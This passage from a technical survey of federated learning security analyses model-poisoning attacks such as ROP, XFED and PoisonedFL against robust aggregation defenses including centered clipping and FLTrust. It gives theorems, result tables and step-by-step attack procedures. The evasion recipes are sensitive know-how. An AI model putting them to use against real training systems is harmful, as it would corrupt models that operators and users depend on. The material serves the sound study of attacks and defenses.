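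| FoolsGold (lowers the weight of similar updates) | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

McGaughey and colleagues report that attack success increases by 47.07% on average, but the table shows an increase of 46.9 percentage points, from about 25% with the ordinary backdoor to 72%. The relative increase is nearly 190%.

The gain was between 31 and 100 points against the first five defenses, but only between −4 and 14 against the other four. RFA and FoolsGold barely stopped the ordinary backdoor, so hiding it could add little. The median and trimmed mean limited both attacks, perhaps because one worker in ten has so little influence on each parameter that the feedback signal stays weak.

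The figure also relies on using whichever of three distance measures in the loss worked best against each defense, a choice the attacker couldn't have made. With that choice, the average gain on CIFAR-10 is 43 points. It falls to 38 if the attacker always uses Euclidean distance, and to less than 4 with cosine similarity, which compares only directions.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the feedback. The study doesn't compare the attack with one that hides by a fixed amount, and staying close to the last global model may be enough to beat Krum. An update that barely changes the model is a short vector, like the small reversals that beat Krum in 2019. But an attacker with a fixed setting would have to guess it, and the settings found using feedback differed between defenses.

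### XFED: no coordination either

Most attacks on aggregation assume that the hostile workers exchange data and agree on what to send. *XFED*, published in April 2026, drops this assumption. Each hostile worker has only its own data and the models it has received. The paper imagines an attacker who spreads malware to many phones and never contacts them again.

Each worker first trains its copy $\varphi$ of the model honestly, then sends

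$$\varphi - \mu\,\frac{\varphi}{\|\varphi\|}$$

The attack shrinks every parameter toward zero, because the paper's definitions make $\varphi$ the worker's whole model. The paper nonetheless describes the attack as reversing the honest update. To choose $\mu$, the worker measures how much the global model changed in each past round. It takes the median change for each parameter, adds four times the typical deviation from that median, and uses the length of the resulting vector. All the hostile workers receive the same models, so they compute the same $\mu$ and push in nearly the same direction without communicating. That direction also changes little from round to round, so the pushes add up.

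The tests covered six datasets, with 20% of the workers hostile. The table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points. Accuracy without an attack was 93% to 96%. For Fang and colleagues' attack, the table uses the version tailored to each aggregation rule, where one exists.

| Defense | XFED | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
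| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | – |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | – |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 | – |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | – |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 | – |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | – |

Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME try to filter out suspicious updates and average the rest. They lost about as much accuracy as plain averaging, which suggests that they let nearly all the hostile updates through. In further tests, making 5% of the workers hostile was enough to break all four, as well as FoolsGold. The older rules lost much less accuracy on MNIST, but on Purchase the median and trimmed mean lost 36 and 43 points. *XFED* counts all of these defenses as broken except FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own small dataset.

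### A defense against attackers who change their behavior

In *EnCAgg* (May 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe a defense against what they call dynamic poisoning. The server must know of at least two workers that are certainly honest. It compares the updates only along the two directions in which they vary most and groups those that lie close together. It then keeps the group around the known honest workers, plus some outlying updates near the group's edge.

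"Dynamic" here means only that each hostile worker decides independently in every round whether to attack or behave honestly. The workers don't observe whether earlier attacks succeeded, so these tests don't cover an attacker like Chameleon Poisoning. On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy without an attack and at least 80.4% under three published attacks, even when 60% of the workers were hostile.

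EnCAgg's designers tested it against an adaptive attacker who knows the rule and sees the honest updates. The attacker simulates the grouping, keeps its updates near the honest ones in the two directions that the server checks, and pushes them in the directions that the server ignores. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but the accuracies are too high for CIFAR-10 and fit MNIST, where accuracy without an attack was 98.6%.

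| Share of hostile workers | Lowest accuracy under the published attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| 60% | 97.8% | 94.7% |

With 60% of workers hostile, the adaptive attack reduced accuracy nearly five times as much as the most damaging of the other attacks, but the defense still worked. As with DnC, a strong push shared by the hostile workers would show up in the directions that the server checks. The attack may also have been far from the best possible. With the same 60% of workers, it lowered accuracy under plain averaging only to 73.1%, whereas one of the published attacks lowered it to 12.7%.

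### What secrecy was worth, and for how long

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, hiding the rule made a large difference only with Krum and AFA. The comparison with XFED doesn't clearly favor secrecy either. In the MNIST results above, the tailored attack on trimmed mean did 6 points more damage than XFED, but on Purchase, XFED did twice as much damage as the tailored attack.

Chameleon Poisoning gives some idea of how long a hidden rule can withstand an attacker who uses feedback. With Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time against Krum by round 50 of 100. The attack took longer against MultiKrum, where its success rate rose from 31% at round 50 to 89% at round 100, and against Bulyan, where it rose from 17% to 79%. Real training can run for many more than 100 rounds, and the attacker can keep adjusting throughout.

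All nine of those defenses used the same rule in every round. Neither McGaughey and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker with feedback against a server that switches rules at random. Switching would make the feedback noisier, but Chameleon Poisoning already averages it over the last three to five rounds, and a longer average would show how often the server accepts the attacker's updates across all the rules it uses. So random switching would probably do more to delay such an attacker than to stop it.

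## Defenses that use past rounds: momentum and centered clipping

Chameleon Poisoning uses earlier rounds to improve an attack. A server can also use them to improve its defense, but Krum, the median, trimmed mean and Bulyan use only the current round.

### Small shifts add up

If an attacker repeats the same small shift in every round, the total shift eventually exceeds the total noise, even when each shift is far smaller than the noise in one round. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 typically add up to about $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, while a shift of 0.1 per round adds up to $0.1\,T$. The two totals are equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the total shift is ten times the total noise.

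Özfatura and colleagues tested how much this accumulation matters by running the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough* against trimmed mean. When the hostile workers reversed the sign of their shift every round, training converged normally. The original attack never reverses its shift, because it takes the direction from the honest workers' standard deviations, which change slowly. Shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

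A server that kept a record of each worker could notice such a shift. If a worker's updates have a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.1 is too small to detect in any one of them. But the average of 900 updates has a standard deviation of 1/30, so the same shift is three standard deviations.

### A limit on rules that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some record of this kind is necessary. Their theorem covers every training method whose result would stay the same if the updates were reshuffled among the workers in each round. This includes any rule that uses only the current round, and any rule that also uses the server's past results but keeps no record of what each worker sent.

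For any such method, there is a training problem with a simple bowl-shaped loss on which

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde x_t)] - f(x^\star) \;\geq\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $\tilde x_t$ the parameters after $t$ rounds and $x^\star$ the best possible parameters. $\delta$ is the share of hostile workers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of an honest gradient, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". The right side doesn't contain $t$, so longer training doesn't remove the error. (The theorem requires $\delta n \geq 4(1+\log t)$, so the number of hostile workers must grow slowly with the length of training.)

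The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Take 1,000 workers, a single parameter $x$, and $\sigma = \mu = 1$.

- In the first situation, everyone is honest. A worker's gradient is usually $x$, but with a probability of 1% it is $x - 10$. The average gradient is $x - 0.1$, so the best value of $x$ is 0.1.
- In the second situation, 60 workers are hostile. Every honest gradient is exactly $x$, so the best value is 0. In each round, about ten of the hostile workers send $x - 10$, imitating the rare values of the first situation.

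In both situations, the server receives about 990 copies of $x$ and ten copies of $x - 10$. Settling on 0 is wrong in the first situation, and settling on 0.1 is wrong in the second. The situations differ only in which workers send the unusual gradients. In the first, they come from all 1,000 workers over time, and in the second, they always come from the same 60.

The argument therefore depends on the hostile workers staying the same throughout training. If an attacker could take over a different set in every round, knowing who sent each update would not help, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the limit would then apply to every method. They suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers can't change identities. This is easy for a few dozen hospitals, but if a keyboard app picks a few phones from a billion in each round, a phone may not take part often enough to build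 up a useful record.

### Failures with no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that several robust rules can fail when every worker is honest. These rules return a value in the middle of the workers' updates, which need not be close to the average.

In a simple example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but Krum and the median always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. The error in this example is as often positive as negative, so it cancels out over many rounds and mainly makes training noisier.

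Skewed data cause a lasting error. If honest values follow the density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \geq 1$, their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26. A server that uses the median therefore underestimates the mean by about 0.24 every round, as if it were under attack, and adding workers doesn't remove the error.

One experiment showed the practical effect on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Each of sixteen workers computed a gradient from one image. Most images came from the two most common classes, so Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) treated gradients from the other eight as outliers. Models trained with these three rules learned only the two most common classes and reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of those classes in the data, while models trained with trimmed mean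 were not limited to 75%.

Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large samples, where the noise is close to a normal distribution. They are more worried about language data and unbalanced datasets.

### Worker momentum

Their remedy has two parts. The first is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

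$$m_{t} = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the worker's new gradient and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the noise in different rounds is independent, the variance of $m_t$ settles at

$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \cdots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ the variance is $0.053\,\sigma^2$, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value. With $\beta = 0.99$ it falls to 7%. An attacker who hides within the honest workers' variation can therefore deviate that much less in each round.

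The cost is that the running average lags behind. With $\beta = 0.99$ it reflects roughly the last 100 rounds, so the model has to change slowly enough for old gradients to remain relevant. The convergence proof accordingly uses a smaller learning rate and a larger $\beta$ for longer training runs. Ignoring constants, it limits the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

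This goes to zero as training continues, which the earlier theorem rules out for methods that ignore which worker sent which gradient. The theorem doesn't apply to worker momentum because each worker's average combines that worker's gradients from multiple rounds.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui et al., 2022) proved a similar result for the older rules. Training with worker momentum and the median, trimmed mean, geometric median or a variant of Krum converges to a point where the gradient is zero, as long as fewer than half the workers are hostile. It converges because the honest workers' running averages move closer together over time, and each rule's error is proportional to the distance between them. In the long run, this shrinking distance also removes the failures that occur without an attacker, since the mean and the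 median of a distribution are never more than one standard deviation apart.

### Centered clipping

The second part is a new aggregation rule. Centered clipping starts from a reference point $v$, normally the server's result from the previous round. It measures how far each worker's vector lies from $v$, shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$, and adds the average of these differences to $v$:

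$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

In the −59 attack on ten workers, with a reference point of $v = 0.9$ and a radius of $\tau = 0.5$, the nine honest workers send 1, so each contributes a difference of 0.1. The hostile worker's difference is −59.9, which the server shortens to −0.5. The result is $0.9 + (0.9 - 0.5)/10 = 0.94$, whereas plain averaging gives −5. No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, and the server never has to decide whom to exclude. The rule also takes little compute, because the server compares each worker with $v$ instead of with every other worker.

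Let $\rho^2$ be a limit on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and $\bar v$ their average. If at most 10% of workers are hostile, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after $l$ repetitions of the clipping step

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar v\|^2 \;\leq\; 3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\;\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar v\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

The first term shrinks with every repetition. The second remains, and no rule can avoid an error of order $\delta\rho^2$. But the constant of 4,000 is so large that, with 10% of workers hostile, the result may be off by 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve the constant.

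Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the server needs to know the variance of the honest gradients to set the clipping radius, and that the limit of about one malicious worker in ten is far below the theoretical maximum of one half.

### What its designers tested

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. The hostile workers flipped labels, reversed their gradients, used inner-product manipulation or used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The main text lists 11 hostile workers for inner-product manipulation and five for the other attacks, but the appendix lists 11 for all of them. The reported shift for *A Little Is Enough*, about 1.06 standard deviations, is the value that attack's formula gives for 11 hostile workers. Five hostile workers would be 20% of the total and 11 would be 44%, both above the 10% that the proof covers.

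Momentum generally improved every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost every comparison. Under the two strongest attacks, its accuracy was very close to that of training without an attacker. Without momentum, *A Little Is Enough* considerably reduced the accuracy of every rule, including centered clipping. This fits the theorem, because centered clipping alone uses only the previous aggregate and doesn't track individual workers.

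Karimireddy and colleagues also compared centered clipping with Safeguard, a rival defense that identifies and excludes hostile workers by their behavior in past rounds. Safeguard therefore applies a worker's first bad update before excluding the worker. With four hostile workers out of ten, a single round of enormous random vectors ruined the model beyond recovery. The researchers also objected that Safeguard's settings had been tuned separately for each attack, since a real attacker can change its attack after the tuning. They kept centered clipping's settings fixed, but tested it only against attacks that predate it.

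### Aiming at the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues built an attack on centered clipping. The attack relies on every worker being able to compute the reference point, which is the previous aggregate. A worker gets the server's last step by comparing two successive models, then divides that step by the learning rate.

Earlier attacks placed the hostile vector near the current honest average, but centered clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate. The hostile vector's distance therefore includes the gap between those two points as well as the attacker's own push. Suppose the gap is 3 units, the push is 1 unit at a right angle to it, and the clipping radius is 1. The total distance is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, so the server shrinks the vector's offset from the previous aggregate to 32% of its length, which reduces the push to 0.32. If the attacker starts from the previous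 aggregate instead, clipping leaves the push at its full length of 1.

The attack is called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It computes a target that is 90% the previous aggregate and 10% the current honest average.
2. It takes a vector of all ones and removes the part that points along the target, which leaves a vector at a right angle to it.
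3. It scales this vector to length 1, adds it to the previous aggregate and sends the sum from all hostile workers.

Centered clipping limits the length of a push regardless of its direction. An attacker needs many workers to reverse the average gradient, but can carry the model off course over many rounds by pushing sideways instead. Momentum helps this sideways attack by making the aggregate change slowly, so a vector at right angles to the aggregate also keeps nearly the same direction from round to round.

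Clipping can increase the error. Suppose five of 25 workers are hostile and each pushes by 1 unit. If the server clips nobody, its result ends up 0.25 units from the honest average in the long run, by a rough calculation. But if honest vectors typically lie 5 units from the reference point because of their noise, and the clipping radius is 1, the server keeps a fifth of each honest vector's difference from that point and all of each hostile push. The error then grows to about 1.25 units. Özfatura and colleagues found that the hostile vectors also looked more normal than the honest ones. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, their cosine similarity to the reference point was 0.44, compared with 0.07 for the honest average.

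### How much accuracy the attack cost

The experiments used the same network and dataset as Karimireddy and colleagues, with five of the 25 workers hostile. The table shows the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all workers' data came from the same source.

| Attack | Clipping, no momentum | Clipping, β = 0.9 | Clipping, β = 0.99 | Trimmed mean, β = 0.99 | Geometric median, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
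| Flipped labels | 85.3% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 85.9% |
| Reversed gradients | 80.8% | 82.3% | 81.9% | 80.7% | 86.3% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 67.9% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 72.3% |
| ROP | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 65.9% | 52.6% |

(The clipping radius is 1. For β = 0.99, this is also the radius that Karimireddy and colleagues' default settings give.)

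With β = 0.99, centered clipping kept an accuracy of 82% or more under the four older attacks, but only 49% under ROP. This 33-point difference matches the loss of up to 33% reported in the paper's abstract, though the main text gives nearly 35% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for the harder CIFAR-100. ROP did less damage on simple tasks. With the same settings, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was still 83.8%.

Under ROP, trimmed mean with momentum did 17 points better than centered clipping. The comparison with *A Little Is Enough* is not quite fair because it again uses the small shift from that attack's formula, about 0.25 standard deviations here.

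Moving the attack to the reference point explains only part of the damage. When the attacker made the same sideways push from the current honest average, accuracy still fell to 63.6% with β = 0.9 and 59.3% with β = 0.99. Starting from the reference point lowered it by another 17 and 10 points, respectively. The rest of the damage came from pushing steadily in one direction, which none of the older attacks did as effectively once the workers used momentum.

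Özfatura and colleagues assume an attacker who can work out the honest workers' updates, but a version of the attack that used only the previous aggregate did nearly as well. It reduced accuracy to 57.0% with β = 0.99. With β = 0.9, it reduced accuracy to 40.1%, which is lower than the standard version achieved. A hostile worker can therefore carry out the attack using only the models the server sends it.

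Five hostile workers out of 25 is twice the share that the guarantee for centered clipping covers. Özfatura and colleagues also varied the number of hostile workers. The next table gives the accuracy of clipping with β = 0.99 and a radius of 1, under ROP and under whichever older attack did the most damage.

| Hostile workers out of 25 | Similar data, older attacks | Similar data, ROP | Different data, older attacks | Different data, ROP |
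|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 79.6% | 83.5% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 83.6% | 65.9% | 81.0% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 48.9% | 60.8% | 26.4% |

Two hostile workers are within the 10% limit. When the workers had similar data, two hostile workers using ROP lowered accuracy by less than six points more than the older attacks did. Momentum accounts for much of this robustness, since accuracy without it was 45.1%. When the workers had different mixes of classes, two hostile workers using ROP lowered accuracy by 32 points more than any older attack did, but the proof does not cover that case.

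### A reference point the attacker can't predict

Özfatura and colleagues proposed a replacement, sequential centered clipping. The server sorts the workers by how closely their vectors point in the direction of the reference point and divides them into three clusters. It forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It averages the first group's vectors, clips the average around the old reference point, uses the result as the reference point for the second group, and so on. A hostile worker doesn't know which group it will be in, so it can't calculate the reference point the server will apply to it.

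They report that this defense withstands ROP completely and that, with β = 0.9, accuracy is nearly the same as without an attack. They also concede a weakness, which is that several hostile vectors can land in the same group if they fall into different clusters. This is most likely with attacks such as *A Little Is Enough*.

A simpler attack may beat the algorithm as written. The server averages each group before clipping, so one hostile worker can send an enormous vector and decide the direction of its group's average. With 25 workers in nine groups, five hostile workers in different groups would determine five of the nine steps. Özfatura and colleagues mention a version that clips twice, which might prevent this. They tested the new defense against ROP and the older attacks but did not design an attack for it.

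### Later tests

Most tests of these defenses by other researchers used different attacks. Before ROP, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested worker momentum against four older attacks, with 25 workers, five of them hostile. With β = 0.99, the rules covered by their theorem did about as well on CIFAR-10 as training without an attack. Centered clipping resisted *A Little Is Enough* but did very badly when the hostile workers flipped their labels. This may be partly because Farhadkhani and colleagues fixed the clipping radius at 5 for every β, while Karimireddy and colleagues shrink it as β increases. At β = 0.9, centered clipping could perform well.

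*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) tests a related defense with worker momentum more thoroughly. In every round, its attacker searches for the most damaging strength of inner-product manipulation and of *A Little Is Enough*. But both attacks start from the current honest average, so no choice of strength turns either into ROP. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) includes centered clipping among its target defenses. The older attacks it compares against are *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack that predicts the next global model. Özfatura and colleagues also point to Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), who describe weaknesses of clipping in decentralized learning, where workers exchange updates without a central server.

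### What the guarantee still covers

ROP refuted the experimental claim that centered clipping with momentum performs almost as well under attack as it does without one, but it did not refute either theorem. The limit on methods that ignore which worker sent what still holds, because it shows only that a record of individual workers is necessary. The convergence proof allows hostile workers to see everything and send anything, so it already covers ROP wherever the proof's conditions are met.

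Those conditions are narrower than the ones in the experiments. At most 10% of workers may be hostile, all honest workers must draw data from the same source, and the server must choose the radius and β to suit the noise and the length of training. One clipping step is enough only if the reference point is already about as close to the honest average as honest vectors are to each other. Otherwise the server has to repeat the step, but the experiments used only one. ROP works by pulling the reference point away from the honest average.

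Even where its conditions hold, the guarantee is weak for a training run of ordinary length. Özfatura and colleagues trained for 6,250 rounds. With two of 25 workers hostile and the proven constant of 4,000, the theorem limits the average squared gradient over that many rounds to about $80\sigma^2$ at best, so a typical gradient could still be nine times as long as the noise in one honest worker's gradient. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to $\sigma^2$ would take about 40 million rounds.

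## Defenses that rely on a small trusted dataset: FLTrust

Centered clipping compares each worker's vector with the server's previous result, which hostile workers have already influenced. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) gave the server a reference that no worker can influence. The operator collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and the server trains on it every round as a worker would. They argue that about 100 examples are enough, so a company's own staff can produce them. Google, for instance, has had employees type on Gboard for this purpose.

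### How the server scores an update

Let $g_0$ be the server's own update and $g_i$ the update from worker $i$. The worker's trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the average, weighted by trust:

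$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\,\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (2, 0).

| Worker | Sends | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Honest | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Hostile | (−59, 0) | 0 | no weight |
| Hostile | (30, −40) | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |

The result is (1.49, −0.44). The two honest workers alone would have given (1.6, 0), and plain averaging of all four gives (−5.25, −10).

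Every update with a positive trust score points less than 90° away from the server's own update, so their weighted average does too. Hostile workers therefore can't reverse the server's direction, even if they are in the majority. They can still push it nearly perpendicular, because FLTrust divides by the total trust, which makes the scores only relative. If every worker sends the same update at 89° to the server's, each scores only 0.017, but the division cancels out the low scores and the server takes a full-length step almost perpendicular to its own update.

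According to the paper's theorem, if the loss is bowl-shaped and the root data match the workers' data, the model approaches the best possible one, up to an error that depends on the root dataset, "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". For a perfectly round bowl with curvature 1, a very large root dataset and a learning rate of 0.05, the theorem's formula implies that the distance to the best model shrinks by at least 3% per round. Under the 89° attack, it grows slightly instead. The theorem as stated is therefore too general, and the case for FLTrust rests on its experiments.

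### An attack built by the designers

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of the workers hostile and 100 root examples. The attacks were label flipping, Fang and colleagues' attacks on Krum and trimmed mean, and a backdoor attack that scales up its updates. They also built an adaptive attack by putting FLTrust's formula into Fang and colleagues' optimization problem. The adaptive attacker sees every honest update and the server's own update. It starts from the attack on trimmed mean, tries random changes to the hostile updates, and moves them in whichever direction does more damage.

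The table shows error rates. HAR is the dataset of smartphone motion readings.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst published attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, different data | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
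| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The backdoor never worked more than 3% of the time. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust did about as well as averaging does without an attack, even when 40% to 60% of the workers were hostile, depending on the dataset. For MNIST with different data, Cao and colleagues report a limit as high as 90%.

The adaptive attack computed its hostile updates from the defense's own formula, which made this a stricter test than the designers of Krum and the median had run. In a side experiment, Cao and colleagues tried a variant of FLTrust that includes the server's own update in the average, with a trust score of 1. On MNIST, the variant looked almost as safe as FLTrust under the published attacks, with an error that never exceeded 0.10, but its error rose to 0.94 under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues don't explain why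 adding a trusted update should make the attack so much worse.

But the adaptive attack was far from the strongest possible. In another variant of FLTrust, which leaves out the rescaling of update lengths, the adaptive attack raised the error only to 0.06, while the scaled-up backdoor raised it to 0.94. The adaptive search could not find this weakness because it varied only the direction of the hostile updates and kept their length equal to that of the server's update.

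The search settings weakened the attack further. The search uses one random trial change at a time to estimate which way to move. The MNIST network has at least about 140,000 parameters, and with the paper's settings each trial change is at least 1.3 times as long as the update it is meant to adjust. A trial that large gives little information about which small adjustments would help. The attack also maximizes damage within a single round, a limitation carried over from Fang and colleagues.

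### Few or unrepresentative trusted examples

On MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 100 root examples had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust. The trusted reference is therefore much weaker than the model it protects, as a trusted monitor in a control protocol often is. Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough on MNIST and that more helped only slightly.

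The mix of examples in the root dataset mattered more. The next table shows FLTrust's error as one class takes up a growing share of that dataset. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the error under the worst attack tested.

| Share from one class | MNIST, different data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.27 |
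| 60% | 0.08 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.90 | 0.21 → 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.11 → 0.90 | 0.16 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

With Fashion-MNIST at 60%, the error without an attack is only four points higher than with balanced data. An operator would see a slightly worse model and no sign that hostile workers could reduce its accuracy to that of guessing. The adaptive attack again did not always do the most damage. On MNIST with similar data and a share of 60%, it raised the error to 0.12, while the old attack on Krum raised it to 0.89.

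FLTrust was the only defense that *XFED* did not count as broken, but those experiments used a root dataset with little bias. In a separate test on Purchase, more biased root data made the model less accurate and easier to attack. *KeTS* (2025) raises the related problem that workers' data may differ too much for any single root dataset to resemble all of it. It proposes scoring each worker by its own history instead.

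### Pushing the same way in every round

Fang and Gong helped design FLTrust and later helped break it. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) first measured how often Fang and colleagues' older attack on trimmed mean reversed the direction in which it pushed each parameter. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack reversed direction on only about 10% of the parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Toward the end of training, it reversed direction on more than 40% of them each round, so successive pushes canceled out and the model recovered.

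Their own attack, PoisonedFL, chooses its direction once and keeps it, so the bias accumulates. At the start, the attacker draws a random sign $s_j$, +1 or −1, for every parameter. In round $t$, all the hostile workers send

$$g^t = \lambda^t\, v^t \odot s$$

where $v^t$ sets the relative size of the push on each parameter, $\lambda^t$ sets the overall size, and $\odot$ means multiplication parameter by parameter. The direction needs no knowledge of the task, because a model moved far enough in a random direction stops working.

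The attacker doesn't know the defense, any honest update or any honest worker's data. It has only the models that the server sends out, and uses them as follows:

1. It takes the server's last step, subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update, and uses what remains to estimate which parameters honest workers change most. This gives $v^t$.
2. It sets $\lambda^t$ to a multiple of the length of the server's last step, starting at 8.
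3. It counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If the count is no higher than chance would explain, the server is probably rejecting the updates, so the attacker reduces the multiple by 30%.

The check in the last step is very sensitive. In a model with 140,000 parameters, a match of 50.3% is enough to rule out chance at the 1% level.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested eight defenses with 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones, so one in six workers was fake. The server picked a tenth of the workers each round. FLTrust used a balanced root dataset of 100 examples, or 200 for Purchase. The table shows error rates in percent for FLTrust and for FLDetector, a defense that looks for workers whose updates are inconsistent over time. "Older attacks" gives the highest error rate among seven attacks, including five in which the attacker could see every honest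 update.

| Dataset | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, older attacks | FLTrust, PoisonedFL | FLDetector, no attack | FLDetector, older attacks | FLDetector, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 | 4.7 | 99.7 | 90.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.7 | 21.3 | 88.4 | 20.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Purchase | 21.5 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 88.8 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

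PoisonedFL also did heavy damage to MultiKrum, the median and trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, it broke FLTrust with one fake worker for every 20 honest ones. Cao and colleagues measured an error of about 21% on MNIST for a server that ignored every worker and trained only on 100 examples. FLTrust's error under PoisonedFL was four times as high.

### Why the trust scores didn't stop it

On Purchase, hostile and honest updates had about the same influence, receiving on average 0.8% and 0.7% of a round's total trust each. The hostile share varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that a hostile update in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the server's update, so the cosine between them is slightly positive or slightly negative. Hostile workers get no weight when the cosine is negative, but they aren't penalized further,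 and when it is positive they get some weight and FLTrust rescales their updates to full length. Honest updates don't score much higher because they come from small samples and are noisy. By the end, every parameter had moved in the attacker's direction.

Pushing the model in the same direction every round isn't enough to defeat FLTrust. XFED does this too, yet it lowered FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST by only 7 points. PoisonedFL did much less damage to FLTrust when it pushed every parameter equally instead of copying the honest workers' pattern. Longer training also helped the attacker. Xie, Fang and Gong trained for 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Cao and colleagues had stopped at 2,000 and 1,500, so their earlier test might have missed some of this damage even with the right attack.

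FLTrust was already weak on the Purchase dataset before PoisonedFL. Purchase has 100 classes, so the server's 200 root examples include about two per class. Without an attack, FLTrust's error was 21.5%, compared with 8.7% for averaging. The Min-Max attack raised FLTrust's error to 65.2%.

The attack depends on fake workers that are easy to create, such as phones simulated on a laptop. Xie, Fang and Gong concede that it would be harder to carry out among banks or hospitals, which usually verify each other before they train together.

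### FLDetector and predictable attackers

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, wanted a defense that needs no trusted data. The server predicts each worker's next update from its last one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

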